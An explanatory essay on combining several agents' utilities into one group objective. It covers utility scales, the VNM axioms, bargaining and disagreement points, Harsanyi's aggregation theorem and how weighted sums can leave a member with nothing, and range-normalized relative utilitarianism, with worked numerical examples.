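# Combining several agents' utilities without overriding any one of them: coherence conditions and disagreement points

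## The problem of giving a group one objective

Preference aggregation combines several agents' preferences into one preference or objective, on which the agents can then act as a group. The problem comes up when a couple plans a holiday, when partners run a firm, or when a government weighs a project that some citizens want and others oppose. Decision theory, game theory and social choice theory (the part of economics that deals with collective decisions) all study it, but they have not settled on one answer. Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that economists use one rule to judge markets, another to judge how well a person's life goes over time, and still others for bargaining.

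A group wastes opportunities when each member acts on a private idea of a fair compromise instead of a common objective. Suppose Alice can either keep 2 units of some good or give Bob 3, and Bob can either keep 2 or give Alice 3. If each counts their own gain double, each compares 4 with 3 and keeps the 2. If both used equal weights, each would give and end up with 3. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which treats cooperation as a bargaining problem, argues more generally that all players have to maximize the same sum to reach an agreement that leaves no such gains unrealized.

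### Utility functions and their arbitrary scales

A list of who prefers what is usually too little information to build a good group objective, because it leaves out how much each person stands to gain or lose. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example that Pearce gave in 2021, in which someone has to choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Under the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Four of the five children prefer the first option, yet almost anyone would choose the second, because the fifth child's death is a far greater loss than one toy for each of the others.

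A utility function is a set of numbers representing one agent's preferences over outcomes and over lotteries, which are gambles with known odds. Preferences over lotteries show how far apart the agent places the outcomes, which a ranking alone does not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can measure how close Bangkok comes to Cardiff by offering the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusting the odds until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

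The zero point and unit of an agent's utility scale are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4. Each number in the second set is four times the corresponding number in the first, plus one, and both sets represent the same preferences. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b.

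This is harmless while there is only one traveller. Now a companion with the opposite tastes joins, who rates Amsterdam 2, Bangkok 0.5 and Cardiff 0, and the pair choose the city with the highest total utility.

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller, first scale | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Traveller, second scale | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Companion | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total, using the first scale | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
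| Total, using the second scale | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |

The pair's ranking of the three cities reverses, although neither person's preferences have changed. Multiplying by four causes the reversal. The added constant doesn't affect the ranking because it raises all three totals by the same amount. A sum of utilities is therefore meaningless until someone chooses a common unit, but it doesn't need a common zero.

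People's preferences do not supply a common unit for comparing their utilities. Two people could agree on every choice among cities and lotteries even if one would love living in Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that if utilities are not comparable between people, replacing each person's utility u with au + b loses no information, even when each person has a different b and a different positive a. A rule that adds utilities needs the stronger assumption that a is the same for everyone.

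Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible collection of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, avoiding a dictator, and ranking any two options only by how the members rank those two. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this impossibility remains when utility functions replace the rankings, as long as each person's utility scale can vary independently.

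### The VNM axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s which preferences utility numbers can represent. Their conditions are the VNM axioms.

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
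- **Independence:** an agent who prefers A to B keeps that preference after mixing each of them with the same third option at the same odds.

An agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) if and only if it always acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique up to multiplying it by a positive constant a and adding a constant b.

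These axioms are the usual coherence conditions for a single agent, and the main argument for transitivity is that violating it can cost the agent money. Suppose someone would swap A for B, and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, this person makes both swaps and then pays a small sum to trade C for A. They now have A again but less money, and nothing prevents another round. A group with a cyclical preference can lose money in the same way.

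Independence is easier to doubt. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case against it in the 1950s. In one version, a ticket is drawn from 100. One option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up. The other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain $2,400. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, the choice is between 34 tickets paying $2,400 and 33 tickets paying $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. Independence forbids the switch because the only change was to a part that the two options share. But the reason for switching is not obviously foolish, since people could be certain of the money in the first choice but not in the second.

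Peitler and Schlag think a group should satisfy the axioms, partly because they find rationality desirable in itself and partly because an aggregation rule should preserve a trait that all members share. The second reason seems weaker. Each member can satisfy independence when choosing for themselves and still want the group to toss a coin over who gets an indivisible prize rather than give it to either person outright.

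### Dividing 100 units

Alice and Bob have 100 units of a good to divide. Each counts every unit they receive as one unit of utility. If they fail to agree, both get 0.

Each pair of utilities the two can reach is a point on a graph, with Alice's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. If Alice gets 70 units and Bob gets 30, the point is (70, 30). They can also leave some of the good unused, so their feasible set, the set of all points they can reach, is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0) and (0, 100).

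The feasible set is convex: the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which founded the mathematical theory of bargaining, derives convexity from lotteries. If the group can reach two points, it can also toss a coin between them. Because each member values a lottery at its expected utility, a fair toss gives the point halfway along the line, and other odds give the other points on it. If the 100 units came as one indivisible object, the only outcomes would be (100, 0), (0, 100) and (0, 0), but lotteries over these three would fill the same triangle. A fair coin toss for the object is the point (50, 50), even though one member will get nothing, because the graph shows each member's expected utility before the toss. Nash accepts that a fair bargain may consist of a lottery to decide who gains.

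An outcome is Pareto optimal when no other feasible outcome is better for some member and worse for none. The point (60, 30) is not Pareto optimal, since Alice and Bob could have (65, 35). The Pareto optimal points make up the Pareto frontier, which here is the sloping edge of the triangle, where the two utilities add up to 100. Finding the frontier doesn't require a common scale for the two utilities. If Bob's numbers were three times as large, the triangle's upper corner would move to (0, 300) and the equal division would move from (50, 50) to (50, 150), but the same divisions of the good would lie on the frontier. Alice and Bob would no longer have "equal utility" when they share equally, which is another sign that the phrase has no meaning until someone fixes the units.

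Pareto optimality is a weak guide to what a group should choose. Endriss (2010) observes in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that giving everything to one agent is Pareto optimal whenever that agent always wants more. In the triangle, (100, 0) and (50, 50) are both Pareto optimal.

The disagreement point consists of the utilities that members receive if they reach no agreement. For Alice and Bob it is (0, 0). Nash's general convention is to choose each bargainer's scale so that the outcome without cooperation has utility zero. This fixes b for each person but leaves a free, so the bargainers have a common zero but no common unit.

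### Three ways to override a member

People who worry that a group will ride roughshod over one of its members may have any of three different things in mind.

A group can override a member in three ways. It can give the member's utility zero weight, so that the group's ranking of outcomes would stay the same whatever the member wanted. It can choose the member's worst feasible outcome when a compromise was feasible, meaning an outcome that every member prefers to their own worst. It can also leave the member below the disagreement point, so that the member would have done better with no agreement.

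A group can avoid any two of these faults and still commit the third. In the table below, each pair gives Alice's utility first and Bob's second, and Bob is the member at risk. The middle row uses a comparison from Endriss, with the disagreement point (0, 0) added here. The other two rows are invented. Lotteries over the listed outcomes are also feasible, but they would not change any of the three choices.

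| Group objective | Feasible outcomes | Disagreement point | Choice | Bob has zero weight | Bob gets his worst despite a compromise | Bob falls below disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility alone | (80, 70), (40, 40) | (30, 30) | (80, 70) | yes | no | no |
| Sum with equal weights | (101, 0), (50, 50) | (0, 0) | (101, 0) | no | yes | no |
| Sum with equal weights | (90, 20), (40, 40), (50, 0) | (30, 30) | (90, 20) | no | no | yes |

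In the top row Bob does very well, but only because his interests happen to match Alice's. Maximizing the objective would have led to the same outcome even if he had hated it. In the middle row Bob's utility has the same weight as Alice's, but he gets nothing because a total of 101 beats a total of 100. The agreement does not make him worse off, since he would also have had nothing without one. In the bottom row he again has equal weight and avoids his worst outcome, which is 0, but he gets only 20 and could have had 30 by refusing to take part. A fair coin toss between (90, 20) and (40, 40) would have given him an expected utility of 30 and Alice 65. Maximizing the equal-weight sum rules out the coin toss because its total is only 95, compared with 110 for (90, 20).

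None of the three tests requires comparing Alice's utility with Bob's, so they still make sense when the scales are arbitrary. Whether a weight is zero does not depend on the unit, and the other two tests each compare one outcome for Bob with another. The tests are also easy to pass. Few people would call it fair to give Alice 99 of the 100 units and Bob 1, but a rule that did so could pass all three.

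Even these minimal demands are hard to combine with the VNM axioms. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group preference that satisfies the axioms and respects unanimous preferences must be represented by a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and the middle row shows how such a sum can override a member with full weight. Nash's bargaining solution starts from the disagreement point and never leaves anyone below it, but Peitler and Schlag note that its choices do not follow from a group preference that satisfies the VNM axioms. This leaves open how much coherence a group can keep while avoiding all three kinds of overriding.

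## Why a consistent group preference is a weighted sum, and whom it can leave with nothing

Suppose Alice and Bob set up a fund that will make decisions for both of them. They want its preferences to satisfy the VNM axioms and to be indifferent between two options whenever Alice and Bob both are. Harsanyi showed in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that the fund's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs, so they can choose only the weights.

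### The theorem

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. Each of n members has preferences over these lotteries that satisfy the VNM axioms, and so does the group. Let u₁, …, uₙ be any utility functions that represent the members' preferences, and let U be any utility function that represents the group's. Pareto indifference is the condition that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. In the version that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) give in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, if Pareto indifference holds, there are numbers w₁, …, wₙ and c such that for every outcome x:

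U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

The constant c never affects a choice, so the group maximizes a weighted sum. Conversely, if a group maximizes a weighted sum and every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too, because each term of the sum has the same expected value under both.

The theorem holds for any choice of utility scales, because multiplying Bob's utilities by ten simply divides his weight by ten. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem therefore cannot guarantee equal weights unless someone first gives meaning to the scale of each person's utility, which rescaling rules try to do. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that it fails when members use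 their own subjective probabilities.

### A proof for finitely many outcomes

Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, according to Peitler and Schlag, and later authors have repaired it in several ways. Peitler and Schlag's version needs only a table of payoffs. The invented numbers below show how it works.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
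| Bob | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The group has its own row of utilities. We have to show that it is a combination of the three rows in the table.

1. **Remove redundant outcomes.** A column is redundant if it is a combination of other columns. Column d equals a plus b minus c in every row, so we remove it. In a larger table we would continue, one column at a time, until no redundant column remained.

2. **Fit the remaining outcomes.** The columns that remain are linearly independent. By a standard fact of linear algebra, the rows can then be combined to give any list of numbers for these outcomes, including the group's. Suppose the group's utilities for a, b and c are 10, 6 and 5. Twice Alice's row plus Bob's row plus 2 gives exactly these numbers. We have not yet used Pareto indifference.

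3. **Turn each redundancy into two lotteries.** Since d = a + b − c, it is also true that a + b = c + d. Halving both sides gives two fair coin tosses, one between a and b and the other between c and d. Alice and Bob each expect a utility of 2 from either toss. In general, we move the negative terms to the other side of the equation. The row of ones guarantees that the coefficients on the two sides have the same total, and dividing by that total turns them into probabilities.

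4. **Apply Pareto indifference.** Every member is indifferent between the two lotteries, so the group must be too. The group values a lottery at its expected utility, so half of 10 plus half of 6 must equal half of 5 plus half of U(d). This makes U(d) equal to 11. The weights from step 2 give the same number, since 2 × 3 + 3 + 2 = 11. They agree because the equation that fixes d's utility for each member also fixes it for the group, and the same holds for every other outcome that we removed.

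Someone who cares about equality may object to step 4. A coin toss between a and b leaves one person with 4 and the other with 0, while a toss between c and d leaves Alice and Bob equal however the coin lands. But a group that prefers the second toss for that reason violates Pareto indifference, because Alice and Bob are each indifferent between the two tosses.

### What each Pareto condition adds

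Pareto indifference allows weights of any sign, which is partly why *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives* adopts it. If everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, the group may prefer the opposite of what the sociopath wants, which gives the sociopath a negative weight. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, identified which conditions rule out negative weights.

| Condition | What the group must do | Weights |
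|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Be indifferent between x and y if every member is | Any sign |
| Pareto weak preference | Like x at least as much as y if every member does | Positive or zero |
| Weak Pareto, where the members all strictly prefer some option to another | Strictly prefer x to y if every member does | Positive or zero, and not all zero |
| Strong Pareto | Satisfy Pareto indifference, and strictly prefer x to y if at least one member does and nobody prefers y | Can all be positive |

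Weak Pareto permits a dictator. If the fund adopts Alice's preferences, it prefers x whenever both of them do, and its weights are 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. Strong Pareto usually rules this out. When Alice is indifferent and Bob is not, the fund has to side with Bob, so it can't give him zero weight.

The proviso about weak Pareto matters when, for example, Alice cares about the outcome and Bob is indifferent to everything. They never both strictly prefer one option to another, so weak Pareto imposes no constraint. De Meyer and Mongin observe that the group could then do the opposite of whatever Alice wants while satisfying both weak Pareto and Pareto indifference.

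If the members all agree on a strict preference between at least one pair of options, weak Pareto is enough to imply Pareto indifference. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about how an AI acting for all of humanity should combine people's preferences, gives a short proof. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B but the group strictly prefers B. By assumption, there are options C and D such that everyone strictly prefers C to D. If we mix a small chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B, everyone prefers the first mixture, so by weak Pareto the group must too. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity the group cannot strictly prefer B to A.

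If the unanimity condition is relaxed slightly, the group's utility function must still be close to a weighted sum. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, lets the group go against a unanimous preference as long as its own utility loss is at most ε. The group's utility function must then lie within ε/2 of some weighted sum at every outcome. In one of Nascimento's examples, Alice's utilities for three outcomes are 1, 0 and 0, Bob's are 0, 1 and 1, and the group's are 0, 0.9 and 1. This violates Pareto indifference, since both members are indifferent between the last two outcomes and the group is not. But the violation is only 0.1, and 0.9 times Bob's utility plus 0.05 is within 0.05 of the group's utility at every outcome. In the original version of the example, which Nascimento takes from John Weymark, the group's utilities are 0, 0 and 1. The violation is then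 as large as the whole range of the group's utilities. Since any weighted sum gives the last two outcomes equal values, every weighted sum is off by at least 0.5 at one of them.

### Reading the weights off the frontier

Weighted sums also arise without any assumption about the group's preferences. If the feasible set is convex, every Pareto optimal point in it maximizes some weighted sum of the agents' utilities with no negative weights.

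Suppose the group has two members, and let p be a Pareto optimal point. The points that are better than p for both members form a quadrant with its corner at p, and none of them is feasible. The quadrant and the feasible set are both convex and do not overlap, so a straight line separates them, and it must pass through p. Some weighted sum of the two utilities is constant along that line, and no feasible point lies on the higher side, so p maximizes that sum. Neither weight can be negative, because the line would then cut into the quadrant. With more members, a plane replaces the line.

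The weights give the direction perpendicular to the frontier at p, called its normal. Suppose the frontier is a quarter circle of radius 100 between (100, 0) and (0, 100), with Alice's utility first. At (60, 80) the normal points in the direction (3, 4), so the weights are 3 for Alice and 4 for Bob. The weighted sum there is 3 × 60 + 4 × 80 = 500, and every other feasible point gives less. The weights also give the rate of exchange near this point, where a small move along the frontier gives Alice about 4 units of utility for every 3 that Bob loses.

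At (100, 0) the normal is (1, 0), which gives Bob zero weight. The point is Pareto optimal, but it doesn't maximize any weighted sum in which both weights are positive. Nascimento mentions such points, which are optimal but not what the mathematical literature calls "proper". Near (100, 0), Bob can gain far more than Alice loses. If she gives up 1 unit, he can have about 14. If she gives up 0.01, he can have about 1.4, or about 140 per unit she gives up. Any positive weight for Bob, however small, would therefore make some such trade increase the weighted sum.

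A frontier can also have a kink, where many different weights lead to the same choice. If the group can reach (100, 0), (70, 60), (0, 100) and lotteries over them, it chooses (70, 60) as long as Bob's weight is between half of Alice's and 1.75 times hers.

The set of achievable utilities must be convex. Suppose a group of two can't use lotteries, and its only options give the members utilities of (100, 0), (40, 40) and (0, 100). The middle option is Pareto optimal, but no weighted sum selects it. If the weights add up to 1, it scores 40, while one of the extremes scores at least 50. If the group can toss a coin between the extremes, each member's expected utility is 50, so (40, 40) is no longer Pareto optimal.

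Even if some weights fit an outcome, the group may not have used them to choose it. The post *Total utilitarianism is fine* explains that the geometry shows a Pareto optimal outcome can come from maximizing a weighted sum, but that Harsanyi's extra condition is needed to show that the group must be maximizing one.

Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed on scales and always choose the Pareto optimal point where their utilities are equal. If the frontier is the line on which the two utilities add up to 100, they choose (50, 50), and an observer can explain this with weights of 1 and 1. If the frontier is the line on which Alice's utility plus twice Bob's equals 150, they again choose (50, 50), but the weights are now 1 and 2, even though the members and their rule are the same. The observer also couldn't have predicted either choice from the weights, because the same weights fit every other point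 on the line. A group that satisfies the axioms must use the same weights in both problems. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* compares the mistake of treating a group as maximizing a weighted sum because weights can be fitted to its choices to saying that any computation that outputs an integer greater than 1 is really multiplying prime numbers.

Changing weights from case to case can leave everyone worse off. In an example from the same discussion, three outcomes give two agents utilities of (0, 4), (1, 1) and (4, 0). The group will have to choose either between the first two outcomes or between the last two, with equal probability. A rule that always favours the worse-off agent picks (1, 1) in both cases, so each agent expects 1. An equal-weight sum picks (0, 4) in one case and (4, 0) in the other, so each expects 2. This is a good argument for settling the weights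 in advance but a weaker one against equality, since agents who cared about equal expectations could agree on the same plan if they considered both choices together.

### How the sum leaves a member with nothing

Alice and Bob again have 100 units to divide, and each counts a unit received as one unit of utility. If Alice gets x units, the weighted sum is w_A·x + w_B·(100 − x), which equals 100·w_B + (w_A − w_B)·x. The choice of x that maximizes this sum depends only on how w_A compares with w_B.

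| Alice's weight | Bob's weight | What maximizes the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 0.501 | Bob gets all 100 units |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Every division is equally good |
| 0.501 | 0.499 | Alice gets all 100 units |

A shift of 0.002 in each weight moves all 100 units from one person to the other. No choice of weights makes the group prefer a 50–50 or 60–40 split to both extremes. Equal weights allow an even split, but they also allow giving everything to Alice. The person who gets nothing may have nearly half the total weight, even when a compromise that gives both people something is available.

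Lotteries don't help. Another commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* imagines six people who all want an indivisible slice of pie. Although rolling a die seems fair, the group cannot prefer it to all six ways of handing one person the slice. The group's utility for the roll is the average of its utilities for the six results, and an average can't be higher than every number that goes into it. If the weights or the scales favour one person even slightly, the group strictly prefers to give that person the slice.

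*Total utilitarianism is fine* calls this sort of criticism "quite silly" because real people have diminishing returns. The more they have, the less they gain from another unit, so the frontier bulges outward. Diminishing returns do remove the jump. If each person's utility is the square root of the units they receive, equal weights give 50 units to each. The sum is then about 14.1, compared with 10 if one person gets everything. Weights of 0.501 and 0.499 give Alice 50.2 units, so a small change in the weights has a small effect.

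The defence from diminishing returns works for goods that people can divide, but not for a single kidney or job. When two people can share such a good only by lottery, the frontier of their expected utilities is a straight line, however cautious they are about other things. The corner outcomes then return, with one person getting the good and the other getting nothing.

### What side payments change

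Suppose Alice values each of the 100 units at $1 and Bob values each at $3. An equal division gives Alice units worth $50 to her and Bob units worth $150 to him. If Bob can pay Alice, he can buy her 50 units for $2 each. She then has $100, and he has units worth $300 minus the $100 he paid, or $200, so both are better off.

Economists say utility is transferable when the members can pay one another in a currency that they all value linearly. The members can then decide who should get the good separately from who should benefit. Bob should receive all 100 units because that creates the largest total, $300, which the members can divide in any way they like through payments. The frontier becomes the straight line from (300, 0) to (0, 300).

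The currency also gives Alice and Bob a common unit, which their preferences alone did not. But with equal weights on dollars, every division of the $300 gives the same weighted sum. With unequal weights, the sum is highest when the other member has given the favoured one all their money. So Alice and Bob need an additional rule to reach an even division.

The separation also depends on whether anyone makes the payments. Peitler and Schlag consider a monopolist who charges students $20 and adults $35. If the government bans separate prices, everyone pays $30. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a good beyond the price they pay, falls from $10,000 to $2,500 for students and rises from $61,250 to $80,000 for adults. The total rises by $11,250. If adults paid students between $7,500 and $18,750, both groups would gain from the ban. Such transfers typically don't happen, so the students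 lose three quarters of their surplus.

When nobody pays compensation, even the choice of currency can change which option comes out ahead. In a case adapted from Peitler and Schlag, one person would give up 3 coins for a bag of grain, and another would give up 2 bags of grain for a coin. A planner can give the first person 1 bag or the second person 2 coins. Counted in coins, the bag is worth 3 and the coins are worth 2, so the first person should get the bag. Counted in grain, the bag is worth 1 and the coins are worth 4, so the second person should get the coins.

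### Members with exactly opposed preferences

Now suppose Bob wants the opposite of whatever Alice wants, so that on suitable scales his utility is 1 minus hers. Anything that helps one hurts the other, so every outcome and every lottery is Pareto optimal. The weighted sum becomes (w_A − w_B)·u_A plus a constant. The group therefore does what Alice wants if her weight is larger, does what Bob wants if his is larger, and is indifferent to everything if the weights are equal. If the weights are equal and a third member, Carol, joins, Alice's and Bob's preferences cancel out and Carol decides everything.

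Even strong Pareto does not ensure that Bob ever gets his way here. Suppose the fund adopts Alice's preferences outright, with a weight of 1 on her utility and 0 on Bob's. Weights of 3 and 2 represent the same preferences, because Bob's utility is 1 − u_A, and 3u_A + 2(1 − u_A) equals u_A + 2. Both of these weights are positive, as the theorem guarantees, but the fund still sides with Alice whenever she and Bob disagree.

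This can happen because the weights are not unique. Fleurbaey and Mongin state that the weights are unique if and only if no member's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. This condition fails when members are opposed, but it also fails when a third member's utility is the sum of the first two members' utilities. In that case, equal weights of 1 for all three give the same totals as weights of 2, 2 and 0, or 3, 3 and −1. We can't tell from the group's choices alone whether it counts the third member or happens to please them by serving the other two. To find out, we would have to know what the group would do if that member's preferences changed.

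*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* argues that exact opposition hardly ever occurs, because even terrorists who hate other people's freedom care a little about something else, which is enough to make some unanimous preferences possible. This seems right for people with many concerns, but it only restores the weight condition. If Alice and Bob are opposed about everything at stake, a shared preference for better weather does not stop the sum from choosing one person's worst outcome.

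### What the theorem shows

Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the largest total well-being, but the classical utilitarians gave little argument for adding up people's well-being. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham tells readers to sum the good and bad effects on everyone without saying why they should be summed. Harsanyi believed the theorem supplied a reason.

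The case for this reading is that every alternative sometimes goes against a preference everyone shares. Suppose that outcome d in the proof gives Alice and Bob 2.9 each instead of 3. Both then prefer the toss between a and b, worth 2 to each of them, to the toss between c and d, worth 1.95. A group that puts enough value on ending up equal would still choose the second toss. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* considers whether equality is worth overriding a shared preference, and argues that people value equality because they dislike risk, and that their utility functions already include this dislike. *Total utilitarianism is fine* likewise holds that a group should adopt its members' attitudes to risk and add none of its own.

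Greaves reports that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for lotteries. After a toss between a and b, one person has 4 and the other has 0, even if both were willing to accept the toss beforehand.

Amartya Sen and Weymark raised a different objection while granting all the axioms. The theorem adds up VNM utilities, numbers constructed to describe choices between lotteries, whereas utilitarianism adds up well-being. In Sen's view, the theorem is mainly a result about how to represent preferences, because it contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" that it shows to add up to social welfare. Suppose each person's well-being is the number of units they receive, but they are cautious, so their VNM utility is the square root of that number. Harsanyi's group then maximizes a sum of square roots of well-being. This gives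 extra importance to people who have little, which prioritarians recommend and utilitarians reject.

Weymark added that even the weighted-sum form is a matter of convention. We can represent the same preferences by the cube of VNM utility, or by any other increasing function of it, and the group's function will then no longer be a weighted sum of the members'.

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer by taking up Sen's demand for an independent idea of well-being. They start with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and they assume this person can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must also be a weighted sum of VNM utilities. So adding well-being and adding some increasing function of each person's well-being give the same ranking of riskless outcomes. If people's preferences are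 varied enough and the functions are continuous, the two sums can agree only when the functions are straight lines. VNM utility then measures well-being, apart from the choice of zero and unit, so anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions also maximizes a weighted sum of well-being.

The square-root example shows what the assumption excludes. Dividing 100 units as (100, 0) or as (50, 50) gives the same total well-being, but the square roots add up to 10 for the first division and about 14.1 for the second, so ranking by total units differs from ranking by total square roots. A utilitarian who adds units must therefore break one of the conditions. For example, everyone might prefer 40 units for certain to a coin toss between 100 units and none, because the square root of 40 is about 6.3 and the toss has an expected utility of 5. The utilitarian would choose the toss for all of them because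 it averages 50 units each.

So the reply succeeds against the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but only for utilitarians who would never override a unanimous preference about risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin say they know of no utilitarian theorist who would call the conditions irrelevant, though they accept that someone might reject them. They also concede that the weights may be unequal, whereas classical utilitarianism requires equal weights.

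Greaves offers another defense of Harsanyi, tentatively arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity. People could say which of two lives was better, but they had not settled what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi proposed one way to make the utilitarians' claim precise and showed that it followed from his axioms, rather than confusing VNM utility with some other quantity they had in mind. Whether or not this account of what the words meant is right, Greaves considers the dispute to be about language.

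None of these replies settles where the weights come from or whether they stay fixed. Mongin (1994) quotes Sen as saying that a true derivation of utilitarianism should let individual utilities vary while keeping the weights the same. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide this because it concerns a single set of preferences. A group could satisfy it while giving Bob a weight of 1 today and a tiny fraction of that tomorrow, when he has changed his mind about something. Mongin sets out to prove a version that covers many sets of preferences at once.

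The theorem can also be read as an impossibility result about voluntary cooperation, because in some cases no weights, by themselves, give every agent a reason to join. In the discussion under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, a commenter imagines two agents, one who wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and one who wants 90% turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of success. If an AI decides for them by tossing a fair coin, each has a 50% chance, so both should welcome the toss. But no weighted sum ranks the toss above both certain outcomes. With unequal weights, one agent is certain to get nothing and would have done better to fight. With equal weights, the AI is indifferent between the toss and either certain outcome, so the agents would be relying on how it breaks ties.

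This reading applies most clearly when the frontier is straight. When Alice and Bob have diminishing returns and would get nothing without an agreement, a range of weights gives both of them something, and they can negotiate within that range, though weights that are too lopsided may still leave one with nothing. But they have to choose the weights before they know every problem they will face, and some of those problems may involve a single object.

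The same discussion describes a way around the difficulty, in which the agents toss the coin first and then build an AI that serves only the winner. That AI satisfies the VNM axioms, and before the toss each agent has the 50% chance that made the agreement attractive. The objection is that the agents jointly wanted the toss itself, and the AI does not embody that preference. The loser has zero weight in every later decision and has to keep to the agreement without expecting anything further from it. A group could prefer the even chance outright by maximizing the product of its members' gains instead of their sum, but its preferences would then violate the independence axiom.

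## Setting the weights by rescaling each member's utility

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine which weights the group should use. One way to set them is to convert each member's utilities to a standard scale and then weight everyone equally. The conversion uses only the members' preferences over outcomes, so the group doesn't need to know what would happen if its members failed to agree.

### Range normalization

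Range normalization puts each member's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1:

rᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − min uᵢ) / (max uᵢ − min uᵢ)

Here min uᵢ and max uᵢ are member i's lowest and highest utilities among the outcomes under consideration. If member i is indifferent between all of them, rᵢ(x) is 0 for every outcome x. The group ranks outcomes by the sum r₁(x) + … + rₙ(x), a rule economists call relative utilitarianism.

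Rescaling gives the same result whatever scale a member starts from. In the example of the three cities, both of the traveller's scales become 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff, so switching between them can no longer reverse the ranking. The companion's utilities become 1, 0.25 and 0. With equal weights, however, all three cities now tie with a total of 1, because the two people want exactly opposite things.

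Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that this is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The theorem needs at least three members and five outcomes, according to *Dhillon & Mertens's characterization of (normalized) range voting*, a summary on a voting-reform site. In plain words, the conditions are roughly these:

- If every member is indifferent between all outcomes, so is the group.
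- The group is not indifferent in every case.
- If only one member cares about the outcome, the group does not always oppose that member.
- Exchanging preferences between members makes no difference (anonymity).
- The group's preferences vary continuously with the members', in a technical sense.
- The group does not turn against an outcome because a member has come to like it more (a weak form of monotonicity).
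- The group's ranking of the other outcomes does not depend on what members think of redundant ones.

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives an example that shows why Arrow's independence condition is too strong. Suppose Alice's utilities for X, Y and Z are 1, 0 and α, and Bob's are 0, 1 and α. Under Arrow's condition, the group must rank the three outcomes the same way whether α is 0.01 or 0.99, since neither person's order of preference changes. Yet Z is almost the worst outcome for both in one case and almost the best in the other. Dhillon and Mertens mainly remove this insensitivity to how strongly people prefer things. Their condition still applies when Z is redundant, meaning that some lottery over the other outcomes is exactly as good for every member. For example, if Z is worth 0.3 to Alice and 0.7 to Bob, both are indifferent between Z and a lottery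 with a 30% chance of X and a 70% chance of Y. If they later value Z at 0.6 and 0.4, it is still redundant, and the group must rank X and Y as before.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule from three similar conditions, and their proof makes it easier to see where the equal weights come from. Separability means that the trade-off between Alice and Bob depends only on their own preferences, so the group can't give Bob extra weight because his tastes are unusual. Some people would want to do this to protect minorities, but they would have to give up separability. Requiring the group to ignore changes that concern only redundant outcomes then makes each weight a constant, so the group can't give Bob less weight for having bad taste either. Anonymity makes the constants equal.

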